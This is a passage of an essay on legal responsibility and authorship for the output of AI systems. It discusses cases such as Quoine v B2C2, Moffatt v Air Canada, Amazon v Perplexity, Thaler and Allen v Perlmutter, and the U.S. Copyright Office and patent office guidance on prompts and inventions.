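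A defender of the tool view can point out that the manager is €10 a day better off and can take back control whenever she likes. This is true if she knows $\alpha$, as she does in the model. But a manager who never studies the rosters is unlikely to discover that Dilip's favourites have fallen in value to her from €80 to €30. At that point, studying the rosters would add €70 a day.

Aghion and Tirole also find that a principal can gain by intervening less, because an agent who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. Dilip may stop looking for clever routes if the manager rewrites every roster. Overruling software doesn't make it search less, so this reason for leaving a subordinate alone doesn't apply to it, and the manager can check its work as often as her time allows.

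Agency law reduces the information gap a little by requiring agents to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts they know the principal would want. Dilip should tell the manager that €60 of the saving comes from splitting Ana's day. The software has no such duty, and reports the split only if its vendor built it to.

### Quoine and the programmer's state of mind

Courts have begun to apply these ideas to machines. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned 13 trades that two parties' programs made with no person involved. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2, a trading firm, bought and sold automatically. B2C2's software set its prices from other orders on the exchange and couldn't run if there were none. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, therefore had it always add an imaginary order to its own list. For sales of ether, he set the price of that order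 at 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market price was about 0.04.

In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that supplied most of the orders on its exchange. The exchange's software began closing the positions of two customers who were trading with borrowed ether. It bought ether at the best price available, which was B2C2's, at about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received 3,092.5 bitcoin for about 309 ether, which would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

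Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the customers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they had happened, so the court examined the programmer's state of mind. It asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the software, knew or should have known that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. The trial judge had considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the program. The Court of Appeal extended the period to the moment of the trades, as WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* points out, to cover a programmer who learns of a mistake later and lets the program keep running.

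Boonen hadn't set out to exploit anyone, so the trades stood. The court decided this by four judges to one, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have undone the trades because any reasonable trader who saw them would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority refused to ask what the parties would have agreed if they had met face to face. The parties had chosen to let their programs make contracts, had not reserved a right to review the results, and were content with whatever the programs did within their set limits. In this they resemble the manager who accepts any roster that satisfies her constraints. The court also relied on a 2007 English case in which insurers were bound by policies that software had issued automatically, even when the insurers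 did not know about them.

It would be a mistake to apply the ruling directly to AI agents, because the court stressed that B2C2's software was *deterministic*. The court defined this as always producing the same output from the same input, but it also said that the software would do just what it was programmed to do and couldn't develop its own responses. These are different properties. Massalin's superoptimizer returns the same four instructions every time it runs with the same settings, but Massalin didn't write those instructions. A language model can also be set up to give the same answer every time, but knowing what its programmers were thinking wouldn't explain why it gave that answer.

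Boonen, who wrote the software, was a director of B2C2, the company that used it. The case therefore leaves open whose state of mind matters when a depot buys its scheduling software from a vendor.

### When a company blames its AI

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada denied responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. The case went before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on the airline's website while booking flights after his grandmother died. It told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. A page linked from the same answer said he couldn't, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

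The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal found this remarkable, since the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. Moffatt got C\$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

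Air Canada plainly hadn't wanted the chatbot to promise refunds that its own policy ruled out, and the tribunal didn't suggest otherwise. Being careless about what the chatbot told customers was enough to make the airline liable. The ruling doesn't bind courts, and the tribunal had no evidence about how the chatbot worked, so we can infer little from the ruling about more capable agents.

California has barred a similar argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue in its defence that the AI did so autonomously. Suppose a scheduling agent at a Californian depot gives Bashir so many night shifts in a row that he falls asleep at the wheel and hits somebody. Neither the depot nor the vendor can escape liability by saying that the AI drew up the roster on its own.

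Under AB 316, the depot can still argue that the roster didn't cause the crash, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the vendor was more at fault. The injured person still has to prove the rest of her case. So the statute stops a company from using the AI's independence to leave a responsibility gap, but it doesn't declare that the AI's choices were the company's. A legislature that fully accepted the gap-filling view could have passed it simply because victims need someone to sue.

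### Who is shopping when an AI agent shops

Amazon and Perplexity disagree about whether a customer's permission covers the customer's AI agent. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against accessing computers without authorization, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court barred the assistant from customers' password-protected accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) summarizes the court's view that an agent's access may be illegal once the website's operator has prohibited it, even if the user has given permission.

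The injunction never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused it and then vacated it on 4 August. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the opinion's central sentence, that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Because the statute applies to the person who accesses a computer, the court concluded that the user, not the assistant, accessed Amazon.

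The court's reasoning depended on how the software was connected, so the ruling supports the tool view less than it first appears to. As Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains, the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, Amazon argued that the assistant's actions should count as Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers were giving the instructions. That argument would have been strong if the court had been asking who chose each click, but it was asking who had entered Amazon's computers.

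The court also had reasons unrelated to choice. Under the *rule of lenity*, courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, and the judges worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users into criminals. They added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

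The judges said they were not creating a general rule for AI agents, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, expects courts to look closely at how much the provider helps and, at some still undefined point, to treat the provider as the one acting. He also asks what the ruling means for users, who may be breaking Amazon's rules if they are the ones accessing it. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

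Amazon asked for a rehearing, and the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then turned to contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). It filed an amended complaint against Perplexity and blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message saying that unauthorized agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". On this argument, a customer can't give an agent permission she has already agreed not to give.

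*Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing in November, the district judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees might be viable. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December, the judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended suit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The law may therefore treat a different party as the shopper depending on whether a customer makes the same request on a laptop or a phone.

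## Copyright and patent rulings on works made from human prompts

Copyright and patent law give rights to whoever made a work or an invention, so applying them requires deciding who that was. Courts can make a company pay for what its AI does without deciding this. But when someone types a prompt and a machine returns a picture, an official has to decide whether the prompt was enough to make that person the picture's author.

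Copyright protects expression, the particular form a work takes, but not the idea behind it. Suppose the depot manager wants a poster for an open day and asks an image generator for a white van at sunrise. Anybody may draw a white van at sunrise, so she can't own that idea. Copyright could protect the way the image depicts the van, including the angle and the light on the windscreen, but her prompt specified none of those details. A short prompt mostly specifies things too general to protect and leaves most of the protectable choices open.

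### The US Copyright Office's report

The U.S. Copyright Office, which registers copyright claims, asked for public comments on AI in 2023 and received more than 10,000. Its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) concludes that, with the systems then generally available, prompts alone don't give people enough control over the output to make them its authors.

The legal basis is a line of cases about people who commission work. In one, a woman told programmers what tasks her company's software should perform and how it should sort data. She was not an author, because she had only described what she wanted. In another, a man asked a printer to combine a series of maps and directed the job in specific detail. He could be the author, because the printer only had to transcribe his work. So a person can be the author of a work that somebody else executes, provided that the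 execution requires no creative decisions.

To show that image generators determine much of what appears in a picture, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a photograph of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday paper. The prompt also specified the weather, the lighting and highly detailed wood. The picture had the cat, the glasses and the pipe, but not the wood. The system filled in the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, which the prompt didn't mention, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, the cat looked very different.

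The Office takes this variation as a further sign that the user lacks control. Variation is good evidence that a prompt leaves choices open, but identical outputs wouldn't show that the user had made those choices, as with the engineer's bracket.

The U.S. Copyright Office calls trying hundreds of prompts "re-rolling" the dice. It gives the user more outputs to select from but no more control, and effort alone doesn't qualify a work for copyright.

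Yudkowsky's measure of optimization gives this comparison some support. Someone who keeps submitting the same prompt and takes the best of $n$ pictures has hit a target of 1 in $n$, which is worth $\log_2 n$ bits. Sixteen pictures give 4 bits and thirty-two give 5. Resubmitting is therefore a very slow way to direct the picture, because each further bit, equivalent to one more yes-or-no decision about it, requires twice as many pictures in total.

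The comparison to rolling dice is weaker when a person rewrites the prompt between attempts. Someone who gets a picture of a brown cat can ask for a grey one, and most of the later cats will probably be grey, whereas studying one roll of a die doesn't help with the next. The Copyright Office says that submitting a revised prompt doesn't seem materially different from submitting a single one. That may be true of the software, but the person has learned something about how it responds to her wording.

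Several commenters wanted detailed prompts to carry more weight. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that someone whose instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect her original conception should count as its author. Christa Laser wrote that detailed prompts can give users remarkable control over elements such as lighting, pose and setting. The Office accepts that a highly detailed prompt could contain the user's own expression, but says that such a prompt still doesn't control how the system turns the words into a picture.

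That answer assumes that a prompt earns its writer credit for the whole work or for none of it. If someone asks for a one-eyed grey cat holding its newspaper upside down in its left paw, and gets one, her request accounts for those features even if the system decided everything else. The Office could credit her with the features she specified and not with others, such as the wallpaper. It might reply that even a request this specific is only an idea, which many artists could draw differently, but that reply becomes hard to believe once a request is detailed enough.

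### Drawings, arrangements and edits

The Copyright Office divides works feature by feature when people contribute something other than words. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a face surrounded by roses and gave the drawing to an AI system with a prompt asking for a realistic cyborg woman. The output kept the outline of the face, the position of the nose and mouth, and the arrangement of the stems. The Office registered the parts of the drawing that remained visible and excluded the system's additions, such as the lighting and the three-dimensional lips.

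Kashtanova had earlier made a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, with pictures from the image generator Midjourney. The Copyright Office registered the text and Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of the pictures, but not the pictures themselves, although Kashtanova had used hundreds or thousands of prompts to get them. This decision is close to the gap-filling view, applied to each feature separately.

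Copyright can also protect creative changes that people make to an AI system's output. Midjourney lets a user mark part of a picture and regenerate only that part. In the company's demonstration, a trail through a meadow becomes a stream. The Copyright Office says that such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let a user control where individual elements go, and that whether the result is protected will depend on what the user did with them in each case.

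Newer systems make it harder to separate prompting from editing. Since early 2025, some have let users change a picture step by step in plain English. Someone who asks for a darker coat, then an open window, and keeps everything else is closer to editing a picture than to generating new ones at random. The Office says it may reach a different conclusion about prompts if the technology gives users more control.

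### Thaler v Perlmutter

The best-known American case is less relevant to prompts than its publicity suggests. In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the author and himself as the owner. The U.S. Copyright Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025.

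The court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, because many of its provisions make no sense otherwise. For example, copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and an author's widow or children can inherit certain rights, but a machine has no lifespan in this sense and no family.

Thaler said that no human had made the picture, so the court didn't have to decide how much a human must do to count as the author. He later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the court declined to consider this because he had told the Copyright Office otherwise. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal. The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* explains that this leaves open whether someone who uses generative AI as a creative tool can own the output.

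### Allen v Perlmutter

Jason Allen claims to be the author of *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he made with Midjourney that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He applied to register it that September without mentioning AI, but the press had covered his win, and the US Copyright Office asked how he had made it.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (16 January 2026) gives the government's account of Allen's method. Allen entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney returned four pictures. He picked one, asked for variations on it, and accepted one of those. He then corrected details in Photoshop and used software to increase the resolution. The Office offered to consider registering his own changes if he disclaimed the rest. He declined, and sued in September 2024.

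Allen's main argument is that Midjourney is like a camera. In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v Sarony* (1884), a company that had copied a photograph of Oscar Wilde argued that a photograph has no author because a machine makes it. The Supreme Court disagreed because the photographer had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. According to Brooks's summary in *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* (2026), Allen says that using AI is no different from using a camera and that 600 prompts are certainly enough for originality.

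The U.S. Copyright Office agrees that using a machine doesn't rule out authorship, but says a photographer owns only what reflects his own decisions. It cites *Harney v Sony Pictures* (2013), about a photograph of a man carrying his daughter piggyback near a church. The photographer's copyright didn't cover their pose, their clothes or the church. Allen described his prompts as covering elements such as subject, tone, composition and use of colour. The Office regards these as ideas, and notes that he didn't claim to have specified how many people appear, what they wear or where the light falls.

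The camera comparison is useful because a photograph also contains much that nobody chose. Sarony didn't choose the shape of Wilde's nose, but he decided how Wilde would sit, and Wilde sat that way. According to Midjourney's instructions, anything left out of a prompt "will be randomized", and even asking for a party with no cake will probably produce a cake.

In another example from the brief, a request for a happy white bunny with low ears produced four bunnies, but the results didn't fully satisfy the objective. Several had high ears, one was missing an ear, and at least one looked unhappy. The brief also includes twelve pictures of a "celadon owl pitcher" that all meet the request but differ in the pitcher's shape, the shade of green and the colour of the eyes, which the request left unspecified. A better model could correct the errors in the bunny pictures, but it would still have to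 choose the details that the owl request left open.

Allen, who doesn't claim that his prompts specified everything, argues that artists have always been allowed to adopt happy accidents. He relies on *Alfred Bell & Co. v Catalda Fine Arts*, a 1951 case about engravings of old paintings. The court suggested that if a clap of thunder makes an engraver's hand slip, and he likes the result, he can adopt it as his own and copyright it. The Office answers that this was a passing remark and that it concerned the engraver's own expression. It says Allen can't adopt a picture that Midjourney made, any more than a client becomes the author of a floor plan by approving it.

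The dispute is about endorsement. Allen clearly endorsed his picture, but the Office holds that endorsement can make a person's own accident part of his work and can't make someone else's drawing his. Allen conceded that picking one shell on a beach may not make someone its owner, but he did much more than pick once. Choosing one picture from at least 2,496 supplies about 11 bits of information, not counting everything he learned and wrote into later prompts. Still, the finished picture must contain far more than eleven decisions.

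The U.S. Copyright Office points out that the record contains no evidence that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th. They presumably affected how Allen wrote it, but nobody can tell how much because he refused to disclose his prompts, saying it would be like explaining a magic trick. His case is therefore a poor test of whether a detailed prompt can determine enough of an image to make the user its author.

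According to *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026), the case was still pending on 25 November 2026, after both sides had asked for judgment without a trial. The judge reviews whether the Office acted lawfully and reasonably on the information it had. Because Allen wants to register the whole picture without disclaiming any of it, the judge can uphold the refusal if more than a trivial part isn't his, without deciding exactly what the prompts contributed.

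Ankit Sahni's lawsuit, filed in May 2026, concerns a photograph he took and had an AI app called RAGHAV redraw in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused registration in December 2023 because he had too little control over what the app generated and because the result, unlike Kashtanova's roses, didn't clearly show the work he had put in. If a court can still see his photograph in the picture, he could win at least in part without the court ruling on prompts. India's copyright office registered the same picture in 2020 with the app as co-author, but issued a notice withdrawing the registration a year later.

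### Other countries

In *Li v Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a similar process. Li had made a picture with Stable Diffusion, another image generator, and Liu used the picture without permission. The court also accepted that an author must be human, but it held that Li was the author because his choice of over 150 prompts and his later adjustments made the picture an "intellectual achievement" that reflected his personal expression.

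The facts of the two cases aren't quite the same, because Li had shown the court his prompts and settings, which Allen didn't do. The legal tests also differ. The Beijing court looked for signs of Li's personal input in the picture as a whole, while the US Copyright Office asks who determined each part of a work. The Beijing ruling isn't binding on other Chinese courts.

In November 2025, a Shanghai court held that the prompts at issue were not copyrightable works. This is consistent with the Beijing ruling, since a photographer's decision about where to stand isn't a work either, but it helps make the photograph hers. Oddly, the US Copyright Office accepts that a sufficiently creative prompt may have copyright even if the resulting picture has none.

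A Munich court refused copyright protection in 2026 for images made with AI. The Decoder reports that the court found the images too generic and noted that nobody had reworked them, but left open the possibility of copyright when a person contributes substantially to the creative process. Japan's 2024 guidelines list the content of the prompts, the number of attempts, the selection of an output and later corrections as relevant factors. The US Copyright Office, by contrast, considers the number of attempts irrelevant.

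When a computer generates a work that has no human author, a 1988 British statute treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for its creation as the author. The protection lasts 50 years from when the work was made. The rule seems to support the tool view, but it applies only when nobody is the author in the ordinary sense, so it gives someone the rights without finding that she made the creative choices.

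The rule does not necessarily favour the user. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), an English court held that the author of the images shown on screen in an arcade pool game was the programmer, not the player, who only decided how to hit the balls. Someone who types a prompt arguably does more than the player, but the company that built and trained the model also made arrangements without which there would be no picture. The British government reviewed the rule in 2021 and kept it, partly because no court had applied it to AI. In December 2024 it opened another consultation on whether to keep the rule.

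### Conception in patent law

Patent law is stricter than copyright about what someone must have in mind. American courts require *conception*, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention. In *Burroughs Wellcome v Barr Laboratories* (1994), a dispute over the HIV drug AZT, a federal appeals court explained that the inventor needs a particular solution to the problem, not just a general goal or research plan. The idea must be clear enough for someone with ordinary skill in the field to carry it out without extensive research.

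Suppose the engineer who asked for a bracket gets one with an unusual hollow rib and wants to patent the rib. She specified the weight and the load, which are goals. The rib came from the 25 yes-or-no decisions she left to the search. She had no idea of it until it appeared on her screen, so under the ordinary test she hadn't conceived it when she typed her request.

Perhaps an engineer who finds an invention by running a search conceives it when she sees the result. In some unpredictable fields, such as genetics, courts accept that inventors can't have a definite idea of an invention until an experiment has worked. *Amgen v Chugai* (1991) held that scientists hadn't conceived of a particular gene until they had isolated it, even though they knew what they were looking for. By that reasoning, the search might count as the engineer's experiment. But patent law doesn't let people claim an invention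 they learned of from somebody else, and it's unclear whether learning of one from software is more like running an experiment or reading a colleague's notes.

The US patent office issued guidance on AI-assisted inventions in February 2024. Because *Thaler v Vidal* (2022) had held that only a human can be an inventor, the test under the guidance was whether a human had contributed significantly to the invention. Merely presenting a problem to an AI system didn't qualify, but constructing a prompt to draw out a particular solution to a specific problem might, as might building or training a system for that purpose. Recognizing that an output was useful wasn't necessarily enough, and neither was owning or overseeing the system.

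In November 2025 the patent office replaced this guidance with a version that describes AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or software. It says that the test of significant contribution does not apply when one person works with an AI system, because the test comes from cases about joint inventors. The only question under the new guidance is whether that person conceived the invention in the traditional sense.

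Calling the AI an instrument resembles the tool view, but it doesn't supply any part of the invention that the engineer hadn't conceived. Under the old guidance, she could have qualified as an inventor by contributing significantly to an invention that the AI completed. Under the new guidance, she must have conceived the whole invention, which could be harder to show if the rib came from the search. She may have no trouble at the patent office, which generally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. The rib's origin will matter more if a competitor challenges the patent in court.

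### What the rights are meant to encourage

Lawmakers grant copyrights and patents partly to encourage people to produce things. The US Constitution allows these rights in order to promote progress, and much of the argument over AI is about whether new rights would do so. Some people told the US Copyright Office that protecting AI-generated work would benefit the public by leading to more of it. Others replied that machines need no incentive and that large amounts of protected machine-made work would discourage human artists. The AI company Hugging Face said that hardly any innovation in generative AI depends on the hope of owning a model's outputs.

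The U.S. Copyright Office found no case for new rights. In *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), its director, Shira Perlmutter, said that protecting expression determined by a machine would undermine copyright's constitutional goals. If the economics changed, a legislature might reasonably decide to protect pictures made from prompts, even though the person who typed the prompt would have directed the machine no more than before. The Office's factual findings, such as that one request produced twelve different owls, are therefore better evidence of who made the choices in a picture than its legal conclusions are.

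The legal author of the depot's poster may not be the person who made the choices in it. If Dilip, the dispatcher, draws it as part of his job, American law treats the depot as the author, even if the manager only asked for a white van at sunrise. If the manager hires a freelance illustrator instead, the illustrator is normally the author, and the depot needs a contract to get the copyright. If she types the same words into an image generator and prints the result, on the Copyright Office's view the picture has no author, and a rival depot can copy it.
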